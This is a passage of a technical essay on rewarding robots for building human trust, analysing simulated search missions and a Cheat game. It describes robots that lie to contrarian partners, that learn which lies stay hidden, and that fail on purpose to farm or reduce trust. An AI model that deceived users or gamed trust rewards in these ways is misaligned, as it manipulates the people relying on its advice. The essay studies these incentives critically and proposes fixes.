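| Assumes reverse psychology, bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Assumes disuse, no bonus | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Assumes disuse, bonus | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

With a contrarian person, the bonus lowers the mission score by 65 points, or about 8%. The study's abstract describes the bonus as building trust "without significantly sacrificing the team performance", which is a fair summary only for people who trust the robot to begin with. The added trust doesn't help the team during the mission either, because in this model a contrarian person with a trust of 0.22 is more useful to the robot than one with a trust of 0.35. If the higher trust has benefits, they come later,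 or the benefit is that the robot lied less.

### The cost of a wrong model of the person

If distrustful people follow the disuse model, as in the column for the disuse person, a robot that correctly assumes this and has no bonus scores −711 and ends with a trust of 0.48. A robot that wrongly assumes reverse psychology and has the bonus scores −763 and ends with a trust of 0.35. Guo and colleagues don't stress this result, but the correct model without the bonus does better on both measures, and adding the bonus to the correct model makes no meaningful difference.

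Three average losses per site explain most of these scores. A person who always takes the better option loses about 45 points, one who always takes the worse option loses about 68, and a disuse person who ignores the robot loses 49. This last figure depends on the intelligence report being right on average, but not on how precise it is. An honest robot's partner, whose trust is around 0.4 for most of the mission, should therefore lose about 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 49 ≈ 47 points per site, or roughly 710 in all, which is close to the simulated figure of 711.

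By the same averages, someone who ignored the robot completely would lose 15 × 49 = 735. So with an initially distrustful disuse person, the robot that assumes reverse psychology is worse than no robot, with the bonus (−763) or without it (−809). Better sensors don't help, because the robot uses the information to choose its lies. Without the bonus, the robot with the wrong model scored −803 when the scan was no better than the intelligence report and −809 when it was much more accurate.

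The opposite mistake also lowers the team's score. If the person is contrarian and the robot assumes disuse, it keeps giving honest advice to someone who keeps doing the reverse, and the team scores −878, which is 110 points worse than with the robot that exploits the person's contrariness. Mistaking a disuse person for a contrarian one, again without a bonus, lowers the score by 98 points.

The two errors lower the score by about the same amount, so a designer who cared only about the score would assume reverse psychology only if they thought the person was at least 47% likely to be contrarian. There is little evidence that people respond to robots this way, so disuse looks like a much better default.

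A designer who can't tell which model is right could use the bonus as a hedge, but it would be simpler and slightly better to toss a coin before each mission to choose between two robots without a bonus, one that assumes disuse and one that assumes reverse psychology. With a disuse person, the bonus recovers 46 of the 98 points lost to the wrong model, and with either kind of person the team ends within 65 points of the best score in that column. The coin toss would average −760 with a disuse person and −823 with a contrarian one, with an average final trust of 0.35. The robot with the bonus gets −763, −833 and 0.35.

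This probably isn't a coincidence, because the bonus fades so quickly that luck at the first few sites decides how the robot behaves for the rest of the mission. For example, if a person starts at (50, 100) and the robot's honest advice is correct at the first three sites, trust reaches 0.44. At a fourth site with d = 0.06, the robot then needs a bonus of 4.9 to stay honest, and the schedule provides 9.5. If one of the first three recommendations is wrong, trust is only 0.37, the robot needs a bonus of 11.5 to stay honest, and it starts to lie. Final trust also varied much more between missions with the bonus (a standard deviation of 0.12) than without it (0.05), which is consistent with the robot staying honest in some missions but not others.

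Bhat and colleagues say the 2021 study demonstrated the need for a trust-gaining term in the reward. Their 2024 simulation, which uses the bounded-rationality disuse model, has no such term in the robot's reward. This is consistent with the table, where the bonus matters only to a robot that expects reverse psychology.

### Which event earns the bonus

A designer who wants a trust bonus has to decide what to reward, how much and when. The 2021 study used one set of choices without comparing it with others, and Guo and colleagues wrote two years later that it "remains unclear how to design such terms".

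Rewarding advice that matches the facts is simple, and in the search mission the person always learns the facts. But this bonus rewards luck as well as honesty. It even rewards slightly bad advice at sites where d is between 0.473 and 0.5, because the best advice there usually turns out not to match the facts. With the bonus of 30.2 at the first site, the danger level at which the robot starts recommending gear to a fully trusting person rises from 0.473 to about 0.484. This distortion is small, but other payoffs could make it larger.

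In their 2022 experiment, Bhat and colleagues tied the bonus to their immediate-reward rule for success. This rule also works in tasks where advice has no simple right answer. In the search mission, the two rules reward the same advice.

A bonus could instead reward the robot for recommending whatever its own scan favours, so luck would not affect whether the robot earned it. At a trust of 0.3, this bonus would have to exceed 15.4 when d = 0.06 but only 4.7 when d = 0.6, where the fact-matching bonus has to exceed 23.6. However, it would reward honesty, and trust would rise only if the honest advice turned out well.

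The event matters even more when the person doesn't always find out the truth. In the Cheat game, trust changes only when the person challenges and the cards are turned over. If the opponent is cheating and the robot falsely advises against a challenge, a contrarian partner challenges anyway, sees the cards and learns that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest and the robot falsely recommends a challenge, the contrarian partner doesn't challenge, so the cards stay face down and nobody discovers the lie.

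Yu and colleagues counted how often the robot successfully misled a distrustful partner under three rewards. One had no trust term. The second added the estimated level of trust to the reward in every round, and the third added it only when trust was low:

| Reward | Lies that the cards would expose | Lies that stay hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust term | 3,484 | 454 | 12% |
| Trust term always on | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
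| Trust term on at low trust | 192 | 1,468 | 88% |

The trust terms reduced the total number of successful lies but more than tripled the number of hidden ones. Yu and colleagues regard the third robot as the best balance between trust and performance, and by their criteria it is, because a hidden lie does not reduce trust. But a designer who wanted an honest robot would conclude from the same results that the reward had taught it which lies it could tell without losing the human's trust.

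### Size and schedule

The effect of a bonus depends on the scale of the task reward. If every cost in the search mission were ten times larger, a bonus of 30 would hardly affect the robot's advice. A sensible way to choose λ is to decide the lowest level of trust at which the robot should still be honest, then calculate the bonus needed at that level. At d = 0.06, keeping the robot honest even with someone who has zero trust would take a bonus of about 44. The schedule used by Guo and colleagues never reaches that, even at the first site. It totals at most 92 points over the whole mission, nearly three quarters of them at the first three sites. Yu and colleagues weighted trust much more heavily. Their trust term can be worth up to 1 per round and a card is worth 0.1, so full trust counts for as much as ten cards, a player's entire starting hand.

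The bonus's schedule should depend on its purpose. Guo and colleagues want the robot to build trust early and use it later. A fading bonus suits this because trust gained at the last site doesn't help the mission. If the purpose is to stop the robot from lying, there is no good reason for the bonus to fade, because the person has as much claim to honest advice at site 15 as at site 1.

In 2022, Bhat and colleagues used a trust bonus that shrinks more slowly, with a weight of w_t × √(N − i) at site i of N, where w_t is a constant. If w_t is set so that a 15-site mission starts with the same bonus of about 30, the bonus at site 8 is still 21, compared with 1.4 under the original schedule. For the person with a trust of 0.3 at a site with d = 0.06, the slower schedule keeps the bonus above the threshold of 17.5 through site 10, while the original drops below it after site 2. The total bonus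 is also about three times as large, so the robot has more reason to depart from the task. At the last site the bonus is zero, and a robot that expects reverse psychology will still lie there.

The effect of the bonus also depends on whether the count starts once, at the beginning of the mission, or restarts with each new plan. The robot in these studies makes a new plan at every site, and Bhat and colleagues explain their weight as a way to support trust-gaining "near the current stage". If the fading schedule restarted with each plan, the robot would face the full bonus of 30 at every site. It would always plan to be honest now and lie later, but it would replace each plan before reaching the lies. The return of manipulation at site 15 in the 2021 simulation is consistent with a count that runs from the start of the mission.

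The bonus can also depend on events instead of time. In the third reward of Yu and colleagues, the formula turns the trust term on when estimated trust is below 0.5 and off when it is above. (One sentence in their paper reverses this, but the results fit the formula.) When the term is on, it equals the trust level, so the bonus rises towards 0.5 as trust does, then drops to zero when trust passes 0.5. The robot therefore gets the largest bonus by keeping its partner slightly distrustful. This may have influenced the results, since the reported accuracies imply that the robot with this reward made about 30% of its decisions with a distrustful partner, compared with roughly 12% for the robot whose trust term was always on.

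*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that changes how it merges based on recent results. The car repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver, who learns to block it if it is predictable and polite, but yields and trusts it less if it is unpredictable. The controller starts with a setting that favours predictable, accommodating merges. It switches to an unpredictable setting when fewer than 60% of the last five merges have succeeded, or when it estimates that the driver expects it to give way. In a driving simulator, 30 people rated their trust on a seven-point scale. The median was 5 for a car that always used the predictable setting, 2 for one that always used the unpredictable setting and 3 for the car that switched. The switching car got drivers to yield about as well as the unpredictable one, but people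 found it harder to anticipate than the predictable car, with a median rating of 4 instead of 6.

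## Limiting what the trust reward costs the task

In 2021, Guo and colleagues chose the size of their trust bonus by hand, then simulated thousands of missions to measure how much it reduced the task reward. In their 2023 paper, the designer first decides how much task reward the robot may give up, and a formula then determines the trust reward. The formula builds on a theorem about added rewards that do not reduce the task reward.

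### Added rewards that cancel out

Suppose a designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the robot

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this kind of reward, known as *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy of an endless MDP unchanged.

A short example shows why. Let four successive states have potentials of 5, 8, 6 and 10, with γ = 0.9. The three shaping rewards are 2.2, −2.6 and 3.0, and their discounted total is 2.2 − 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.81 × 3.0 = 2.29. But 2.29 is also 0.729 × 10 − 5, which involves only the last potential and the first. The 8 and the 6 drop out because each enters the sum twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount. Over T steps this *telescoping* sum is

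F₁ + γF₂ + … + γ^(T−1)F_T = γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In an endless task, γ^T goes to zero, so the total shaping reward is −Φ(first state). The robot can't choose its first state, so shaping shifts every policy's score by the same amount, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

The proof assumes that γ^T Φ vanishes as T grows, as it must if the potential is bounded. In the Beta trust model, accumulated good experience, α, can grow without bound, but only by w^s per site, so discounting still drives γ^T Φ to zero. *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) extends the theorem to tasks with unbounded costs, provided that the potential meets certain conditions.

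The 1999 paper also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward is sure to be harmless. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested one of the unsafe forms on simulated agents that had to cross a grid to a goal. The agents received a bonus for every step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. They calculated that an agent could collect a discounted total bonus of about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two cells, which is on the same scale as the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

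The theorem is a problem for a designer who wants to make a robot more trustworthy. In an endless mission, the designer could set the potential to a million times the person's trust, and the robot would mislead distrustful people exactly as before.

### What remains when the mission ends

The search mission stops after fifteen sites, and 0.9^15 is about 0.21, so about a fifth of the final potential remains in the sum. The final potential depends on what the robot did.

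*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this residue reverses an agent's choice between two final states. The first state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the first, which has the lower reward, whenever γ is above about 0.1.

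Grześ's earlier proposal was to leave out the shaping reward on the last step, but the same difference in potential can occur one step before the end, so the potential of the final state has to be set to zero instead. With that potential at zero, the shaping reward at site 15 of the search mission would be −Φ(s₁₅) whether the robot's advice turned out right or wrong. A success at site 14 would still earn a reward for moving to a state with a higher potential, but the shaping reward at site 15 would cancel all of it. The same cancellation applies to every earlier site.

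Setting the final potential to zero in every mission restores the theorem, but it also brings back the original problem, because the trust reward then has no effect on a robot that plans optimally. If final potentials differ, the trust reward can change what the robot does, but it can also reduce the task reward. A potential-based reward can influence an optimal robot only through the potential left at the end of a mission, so a designer can't have both a trust reward that changes the robot's behavior and a guarantee that no task reward is lost.

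(A robot that is still learning is a different matter. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set final potentials to zero, and some of their agents had to avoid lava. A potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths early in training, even though entering the lava was never the best policy.)

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) derives a number of steps beyond which a bounded potential is guaranteed to leave the best policy the same as in the endless, unshaped task. With the search mission's payoffs, a potential between 0 and 100, and a gap of one point between the best policy and the runner-up, the formula gives 67 sites, so there is no such guarantee for a mission with fifteen.

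Recent theory has mostly looked for more kinds of added reward that don't change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for bonuses that encourage exploration, and again removes the leftover potential at the last step. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) goes beyond the potential form. Bahrpeyma explains that it uses the learner's own estimates to correct the bonus at each step, so that the best action for the task stays the best. Either method, applied to a trust bonus, would remove the part that stops a planning robot from lying.

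### A bound on the loss

Guo and colleagues keep the residue and limit its size. They take the Markov game described earlier, with N rounds and a person whose policy f is fixed, and compare two robots. One follows π*, the best policy for the task reward alone. The other follows π′, the best policy for the task reward plus a potential-based trust reward. The *performance loss* is the difference between their expected discounted task rewards,

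V(π*) − V(π′)

where V counts only the task reward. The designer chooses ε, the largest acceptable loss. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the loss is at most ε if

E[Φ(final state) under π′] − E[Φ(final state) under π*] ≤ γ^(−N) ε

The proof takes three steps:

1. By the telescoping sum, the expected trust reward that a policy π collects over the mission is G(π) = γ^N E[Φ(final state) under π] − Φ(first state).
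2. Since π′ is the best policy for the combined reward, V(π′) + G(π′) is at least V(π*) + G(π*). Rearranged, V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ G(π′) − G(π*).
3. The starting potential is the same in both G terms and cancels. What remains on the right is γ^N times the difference in expected final potential, which the condition keeps at or below ε.

The shaped robot gives up task reward only when the trust reward more than makes up for it. If the trust reward can differ by at most ε between the two robots, the shaped robot loses at most ε in task reward.

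The condition is hard to check as it stands, because π′ depends on the potential that the designer is still trying to choose. A corollary replaces the averages with extremes: the highest final potential that the shaped robot might reach, minus the lowest that the original robot might reach. That still refers to both policies, but the Beta trust model removes the dependence. If K of the robot's N recommendations prove correct, the person's totals end at

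α = α₁ + w^s K and β = β₁ + w^f (N − K)

These points lie on a straight line, whatever the robot does. With the 2021 settings and a person who starts at (50, 100), the line runs from (50, 400), where trust is 0.11, to (200, 100), where trust is 0.67. The designer only needs a potential that varies by no more than γ^(−N) ε along this line.

Many potentials meet that requirement, and Guo and colleagues look for the one that separates success from failure most strongly. They restrict the search to linear potentials, Φ = aα + bβ. A success then earns γ(aw^s − bw^f) more trust reward than a failure would. Along the line, each additional correct recommendation raises the final potential by aw^s − bw^f, so the whole line spans N times that amount. The problem is a *linear program*, meaning that both the goal and the constraints are linear in a and b:

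maximise aw^s − bw^f, subject to N × |aw^s − bw^f| ≤ γ^(−N) ε

The maximum is γ^(−N) ε/N. Many pairs of a and b reach it, so Guo and colleagues set b = 0, which gives

Φ = γ^(−N) ε α / (N w^s)

The factor γ^(−N) exactly offsets the discount on the residue. Without it, the trust reward would lose its influence as missions got longer.

### The simulation

Guo and colleagues tested the formula on the search mission with a reverse-psychology person. They computed the robot's best first recommendation at the nearly safe site (d = 0.06) for a range of starting totals α₁ and β₁.

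With ε = 0 there is no trust reward, and the robot misled people whose trust was below about 0.5. With ε = 30 it was honest in more states, and with ε = 300 it was honest in most of the plotted states. The lost task reward stayed within ε each time, as the theorem guarantees.

At high ε, the team's expected task reward was also higher when the person began with more trust. This follows from the reverse-psychology model when the robot no longer exploits distrust.

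The published results show the robot's first recommendation and the expected scores, but not how trust develops during a mission. The paper's claim that the method increases trust is therefore based on the robot being honest in more states.

### What the robot is paid for

The paper does not take the next step, but its formula has a much simpler equivalent. (The derivation and figures in the rest of this discussion are not from the paper. It does not state the number of sites or the trust weights for its simulation, so the figures use the 2021 values of N = 15, w^s = 10 and w^f = 20.)

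Over a whole mission, the trust reward adds up to γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). Substituting the potential, with a final α of α₁ + w^s K, gives

ε(α₁ + w^s K)/(N w^s) − γ^(−N) ε α₁/(N w^s) = εK/N − C

where C = ε α₁(γ^(−N) − 1)/(N w^s) depends only on the starting state. The shaped robot therefore maximises

discounted task reward + εK/N − C

The trust reward gives the robot ε/N for each correct recommendation, plus a constant that the robot can't affect. The bound follows because K, the number of correct recommendations, lies between 0 and N, so the total trust reward can't differ by more than ε between any two policies.

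With fifteen sites, the robot receives 2 points per correct recommendation when ε = 30 and 20 points when ε = 300. At d = 0.06, this reward gives honesty an advantage of 0.88 times its size, which is 1.76 points for ε = 30 and 17.6 for ε = 300. Lying to a contrarian person with trust level t saves (1 − 2t) × 38.4 points. Ignoring later sites, the trust level above which the robot is honest at the first site therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.477 with ε = 30, and to 0.271 with ε = 300. This fits the growth of the honest region in the simulation.

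The payment does not shrink with time, but the discounted task reward does. At site n, a correct recommendation is worth ε/N divided by γ^(n−1) when measured against the injuries and delays at that site. The columns headed "honest above" give the lowest trust at which honesty pays if d = 0.06:

| Site | Correct advice is worth (ε = 30) | Honest above | Correct advice is worth (ε = 300) | Honest above |
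|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.47 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.45 | 42 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 8.7 | 0.40 | 87 | 0 |

The 2023 reward grows over the mission, whereas the fading bonus from 2021 was worth 30 at the first site and almost nothing at the last. It suits a designer who wants honesty throughout, but is less suitable for building trust early. A longer mission makes the imbalance worse. With fifty sites and ε = 30, a correct recommendation is worth 0.6 points at the first site and about 105 at the last.

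The formula can also make the trust reward negative after a success. The reward is then proportional to γ(α + w^s) − α, which is negative once α exceeds γw^s/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this limit is 9w^s, or 90 in the search mission, and a person who starts at (100, 50) is already past it. With ε = 30, the robot then receives −1.0 for advice that proves correct and −9.7 for advice that proves wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues propose that a trust reward should never be negative when trust rises, but their linear potential breaks that rule.

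A robot that plans the whole mission is unaffected by the sign, because success still earns 8.7 more than failure. Only 2.0 of that difference comes at the first site. The other 6.7 is the discounted total from the fourteen later sites, where the extra 10 points of α reduce the trust reward by 0.97 each. A robot that looked only one site ahead would miss those later reductions and act as if the bonus were more than four times as large.

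The constant C explains a result that puzzled Guo and colleagues. At ε = 300, the shaped robot's total expected reward was highest when it started with a distrustful person. They suggested that trust rewards dominate the total at that setting and that low-trust states offer more opportunity to earn them. Trust rewards do dominate, but most of the pattern probably comes from the starting potential that the telescoping sum subtracts. Raising α₁ from 50 to 100 increases C by 386 points. If the robot is honest throughout, starting at (100, 50) instead of (50, 100) improves the task reward by only about 45, so the shaped total still falls steeply. By the same reasoning, a person at (100, 100) should have a much lower shaped value than one at (50, 50), although both have a trust of 0.5. This doesn't change the robot's advice, but it would matter if someone used the shaped values to choose the robot's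 partner, because the values would favour people who have had little good experience with the robot.

A designer can avoid both oddities by letting the potential change over time. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this, provided each step uses the current potential for the state the robot leaves and the next potential for the state it enters. If the potential at site n is εα/(N w^s γ^(n−1)), a success at that site earns ε/(Nγ^(n−1)) and a failure earns nothing. The robot's best policy is the same as under the 2023 formula, so that formula amounts to an ordinary trust bonus that grows by 11% from one site to the next.

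### How much the guarantee is worth

The second step of the proof applies to any added reward, and the potential form only makes the total easier to calculate. For example, the 2021 bonus can add between 0 and 77 discounted points over a mission, so it can't reduce the discounted task reward by more than 77 points.

*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) applies the same argument to a quite different system, in which a learned critic's scores supplement the reward for managing memory. If those scores can add or subtract at most β in total, the best policy for the combined reward earns an original reward within 2β of the maximum. In that system, 2β is 17.6 points and a typical episode is worth around 50, and the paper states that the bound is not a tight practical limit.

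The guarantee in the search mission is also loose. A person who always takes the worse option loses about 23 points more per site than one who always takes the better option, or 185 over the mission after discounting. No robot could therefore lose 300 points on average, so the guarantee at ε = 300 excludes nothing. At ε = 30 it excludes some robot behavior, but the robot still lies to most people who distrust it.

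Using realistic values of K is an easy improvement. A robot that knows each site's danger will be correct about 75% of the time if it is always honest and 25% if it always lies. The expected trust rewards of any two policies therefore differ by at most ε/2, so ε = 30 actually limits the average loss to 15 points and ε = 300 limits it to 150.

Even 150 overstates the typical loss from honesty. In the 2021 simulation, a contrarian partner with a starting trust of 0.33 lost 110 more points with a robot that was always honest than with one that exploited the contrariness. If that difference is spread evenly over the mission, it comes to about 58 points after discounting.

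The guarantee limits only how much task reward the robot would lose to the trust reward according to its own model. If the robot assumes reverse psychology but the person actually falls back on the intelligence report, that error alone lowers the task reward by about 98 undiscounted points. A robot with ε = 30 could therefore score far more than 30 points below the best robot for that person without contradicting the theorem. Guo and colleagues also assume that the robot has already learned w^s and w^f and that the person's policy never changes. They tested the method only in simulation, with no human participants.

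The paper lists two limitations. The condition in the theorem is sufficient but not necessary, so a potential that fails it may still cause only a small loss. The paper also tests only linear potentials. An obvious alternative is to make the potential proportional to expected trust, α/(α + β). With this potential scaled to meet the same bound and a person who starts at (50, 100), the first correct recommendation of the mission would add 0.045ε if all the others were wrong, and the fifteenth would add 0.097ε if all the others were right. The linear potential adds 0.067ε for each correct recommendation, so the choice between the two makes a modest difference.

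### Hidden trust and people who adapt

In the 2023 model, the robot calculates α and β from its own record, so nothing in its state is hidden. A robot that infers trust from a person's behaviour has only a belief about that trust. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues therefore assign potentials to beliefs instead of states. One option is to use the average potential of the states the robot considers possible. The robot always knows its own belief, so the sum still telescopes.

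Eck and colleagues tested reward shaping on a simulated agent that had to decide which rocks in a grid to sample. It earned 10 points for a good rock, lost 10 for a bad one and earned 10 for leaving. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it tended to take the certain 10 points and leave. Adding a potential that favoured learning about the rocks before leaving raised its score considerably. They deliberately kept the final potential nonzero to stand in for rewards beyond the planning horizon. Grześ points out that their guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged then holds only as the horizon becomes very long.

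The residue in the search mission could likewise estimate the value of trust after the mission, which gives the designer a way to choose ε. Suppose the person follows the disuse model and will search another fifteen sites with the robot. A person who always follows good advice saves about 4 points per site compared with one who ignores the robot. The difference between the best and worst possible final trust, 0.67 and 0.11, would then be worth about 2.2 points at each site of the next mission. Discounted site by site back to the start of the first mission, that adds up to about 3.6 points, so on this basis ε should be around 4. A much larger ε needs another justification, such as the view that a robot shouldn't lie to people even when lying gets better results.

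These results all treat the person as part of the environment. If the person and the robot adapt to each other, there may be no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is to preserve the *Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of policies where neither player would gain by changing only their own policy. Grześ reports that Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria in games that never end.

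Over a finite number of rounds, a non-zero final potential can create new equilibria. Grześ shows this with a two-step game in which the first player can choose a safe route worth 9 to both players. On the other route, both get 10 if their second moves match and lose 10 if they don't. Losing 10 is not an equilibrium, because the first player would rather take the safe route, but it becomes an equilibrium if the designer gives the losing end state a large enough potential. The 2023 trust reward relies on non-zero final potentials, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a person who also learns, and nobody appears to have worked out a version that does.

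### Computing the whole trade-off instead

A designer could also compute the *Pareto front* between task reward and trust, which is the set of policies that can't improve on one without doing worse on the other. Guo and colleagues decided against this because it can take a lot of computation and someone still has to choose a point on the front. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues study shaping with several goals in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward is a vector with one component for each objective.

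With the reward of ε/N, the robot in the 2023 method maximises a weighted sum of task reward and the expected number of correct recommendations. When both weights are positive, the best policy for such a sum always lies on the Pareto front for those two quantities. Each value of ε gives a point on the front, and raising ε moves the robot towards more correct advice. Choosing at random between two neighbouring policies before the mission gives the points between them. Guo and colleagues solved the game for four values of ε, so they had already computed points on the front for each starting state.

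The computation in this example is also small. For a given starting state, only the number of earlier correct recommendations can differ before each site, so the robot plans for 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 combinations of site and count. Tasks with many more states would be harder, but each additional point on the front requires only one more run of the same planning method.

ε is expressed in points of task reward, which are easier to judge than an abstract weight. A designer can keep this advantage without relying on the loose bound by solving the game, calculating the actual loss and raising the trust reward until the loss reaches the limit. For a contrarian partner who starts at (50, 100), the 2021 results suggest that a limit of 60 discounted points is enough for the robot to be honest throughout the mission. By contrast, the formula with ε = 60 gives only 4 points for a correct recommendation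 at the first site, and at d = 0.06 the robot would still lie there to anyone with trust below about 0.45.

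## Checking what the shaped robot now optimises

A designer who has limited the loss of task reward still has to find out how the robot will earn the trust reward. Behaviour that has little to do with being trustworthy can still raise the robot's estimate of trust and earn the reward.

### Being right and giving good advice

The 2021 trust bonus rewards advice that matches what the person finds. With the original payoffs, this is nearly the same as rewarding good advice, because the two differ only when the danger d is between 0.473 and 0.5. Suppose the threats are deadlier, so that meeting one without gear costs 210 instead of 110. The expected cost without gear becomes 6 + 204d, and gear is the better choice whenever d is above 44/193, or about 0.228.

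The bonus still favours the advice that is more likely to match the facts. At d = 0.3, a fully trusting person loses 53.3 points on average with gear and 67.2 without it, so gear saves 13.9 points. But "no gear" matches the facts 70% of the time and "gear" only 30%, so a bonus of λ adds 0.4λ more, on average, to the robot's reward for advising "no gear". Ignoring later sites, any bonus above about 35 makes the robot send the person in without gear.

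More generally, the robot starts recommending gear to a fully trusting person at

d = (44 + λ) / (193 + 2λ)

The bonus of 30.2 at the first site of the 2021 schedule moves this point from 0.228 to 0.293. The 2023 reward with ε = 300 is worth 87 points at the last site, which moves the point to 0.357. As λ grows, the point approaches 0.5. The robot is then right as often as it can be, but a person who always follows it loses 57.6 points per site and meets a threat unprotected at one site in eight. With the best advice, they would lose 50.5 points per site and meet a threat unprotected at one site in 38. If they ignored the robot and wore the gear everywhere, they would lose 55.5 points per site.

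Bhat and colleagues counted advice as a success when following it gave the higher immediate reward. That rule doesn't help here, because it rewards the same advice. Using gear still gives the higher immediate reward whenever there is a threat and the lower one whenever there isn't.

A better repair is to scale the bonus by what was at stake. Wearing gear saves 149 points if there is a threat, and leaving it off saves 44 if there isn't. A correct "gear" would therefore earn 149c and a correct "no gear" 44c, for some constant c. The expected bonuses are then 149cd and 44c(1 − d), which are equal at d = 0.228, so the bonus no longer favours the wrong option at any danger level.

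The bonus is also easier to size in this version. Lying to a contrarian person with trust t saves (1 − 2t) × |193d − 44|, while the scaled bonus favours honesty by c × |193d − 44|. The danger d cancels, so if we ignore later sites, the robot is honest at every danger level as long as c is above 1 − 2t. The designer needs to know how the person weighs injury against delay, but setting the task reward already requires that.

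Even with a repaired bonus, careful advice can lower trust in the robot. If the robot recommends gear at d = 0.3, the site will be empty seven times in ten, and the Beta model counts each empty site as a failure. For a person at (100, 50), this good advice lowers expected trust by 0.049 on average, while the bad advice lowers it by only 0.009.

### Paying for a target level of trust

Trust can be too high as well as too low, so a designer might reward movement towards a target level. Guo and colleagues (2023) suggest a trust reward that is positive when a round moves expected trust closer to a target t\* and negative when it moves trust further away. They offer this as an example and don't simulate it.

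In the Beta model, a success always raises expected trust, a failure always lowers it, and nothing else changes it. When trust is above the target, the robot can therefore earn the reward only by failing.

If the target trust is 0.75, roughly how often an honest robot's advice matches the facts in this mission, then a person at (100, 20) is above it, with a trust of 0.83. Correct advice would raise their trust to 0.85, and wrong advice would lower it to 0.71, which is closer to the target. If the next site has d = 0.94, the robot can make its advice almost certain to be wrong by telling the person to leave the gear off. With the original payoffs, a disuse person then loses about 36 more points on average and walks into a threat unprotected about four times in five. A reward of 21 points for moving trust towards the target, with an equal penalty for moving it away, is enough to make this advice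 the robot's best action at that site.

The simplest fix is to switch the trust reward off above the target. This removes the robot's incentive to fail on purpose, but leaves it with no incentive to correct overtrust.

The robot could correct overtrust more honestly by stating its uncertainty. At the site with d = 0.3, it could tell the person that a threat is unlikely but that gear is still worth wearing. This warns them at a site where the robot is unsure, and it keeps the advice from looking like a mistake if the building turns out to be empty. A staged failure at d = 0.94 teaches them to doubt the robot where its advice is most reliable.

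To plan with such statements, the robot needs a trust model in which messages affect trust, and the Beta model doesn't include messages. The designer also needs a way to reward honest statements. One option is the Brier score, which people use to grade weather forecasts. If the robot states a probability p, it loses (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a threat and 0 for none. A robot that believes the probability of a threat is 0.3 expects to lose 0.21 if it says so and 0.30 if it claims that the site is certainly safe. The expected loss is always smallest when the robot states what it believes, and the robot never gains by failing.

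A stated probability is short, and after enough sites anyone can compare it with how often there was a threat. Longer explanations are harder to check. Mazzola and colleagues, who see transparency as one of the main routes to justified trust, warn that explanations from large language models can be convincing but wrong, or can fail to reflect how the system reached its decision. They also warn that too much information can overwhelm people.

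### Easy sites, early failures and hidden errors

In the Beta model, an easy success counts as much as a hard one. If the robot could choose the order of the sites, a fading bonus would give it a reason to start with the clear-cut ones. Someone who starts at (100, 50) and sees eight correct recommendations in a row reaches a trust of 0.78. If the doubtful sites come next, where the robot is right only a little more than half the time, the person trusts it most just as its advice gets worse. To prevent this, a designer can reward the robot only for improving on the intelligence report. If the report already puts the danger at 0.05, the robot gets no reward for agreeing that the site is safe.

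A robot that is rewarded for every rise in trust but not penalised for a fall can earn more by failing early. Suppose that it can succeed or fail at will and that its partner starts at (100, 50). Fifteen successes raise trust from 0.67 to 0.83, a rise of 0.167. If the robot instead fails at the first two sites and succeeds at the other thirteen, trust drops to 0.53 and then climbs to 0.72, a rise of 0.192. The robot earns 15% more reward by failing first, but its partner ends up trusting it less.

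The simulated cyclist that rode in circles is the classic case of this kind of reward farming. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to stay balanced while riding to a particular place. The agent earned a reward for moving towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it could collect the reward again on every loop. (About twenty years later, newer algorithms learned both tasks without any shaping reward.) *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces several well-known bugs like this one to rewards that lack the potential-based form.

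The remedy is to penalise the robot for each fall in trust at the same rate as it is rewarded for each rise. Without discounting, its total reward from changes in trust is then final trust minus initial trust. Two early failures reduce that total from 0.167 to 0.052, so the robot no longer gains from them. With discounting, the penalty has to follow the potential-based formula.

This does nothing about mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose the robot keeps its bonus unless the person notices a mistake, and the person notices a fraction q of mistakes. The expected loss of bonus from false advice is then q times what it would be if the person noticed every mistake, so the bonus has to be 1/q times as large to keep the robot honest. At d = 0.06, with a contrarian person whose trust is 0.3, the bonus needed rises from 17.5 to 35 if half of all mistakes go unnoticed.

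A designer could instead check a random selection of sites and reward the robot only for advice that proves correct there. If one site in five is checked, a reward five times as large gives the robot the same incentive as checking them all. But the robot must not be able to tell which sites will be checked. The robot in the Cheat game could predict which of its lies would stay hidden, and no bonus can discourage a lie when the robot can predict with certainty that it won't affect its reward.

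### A reason to influence the person

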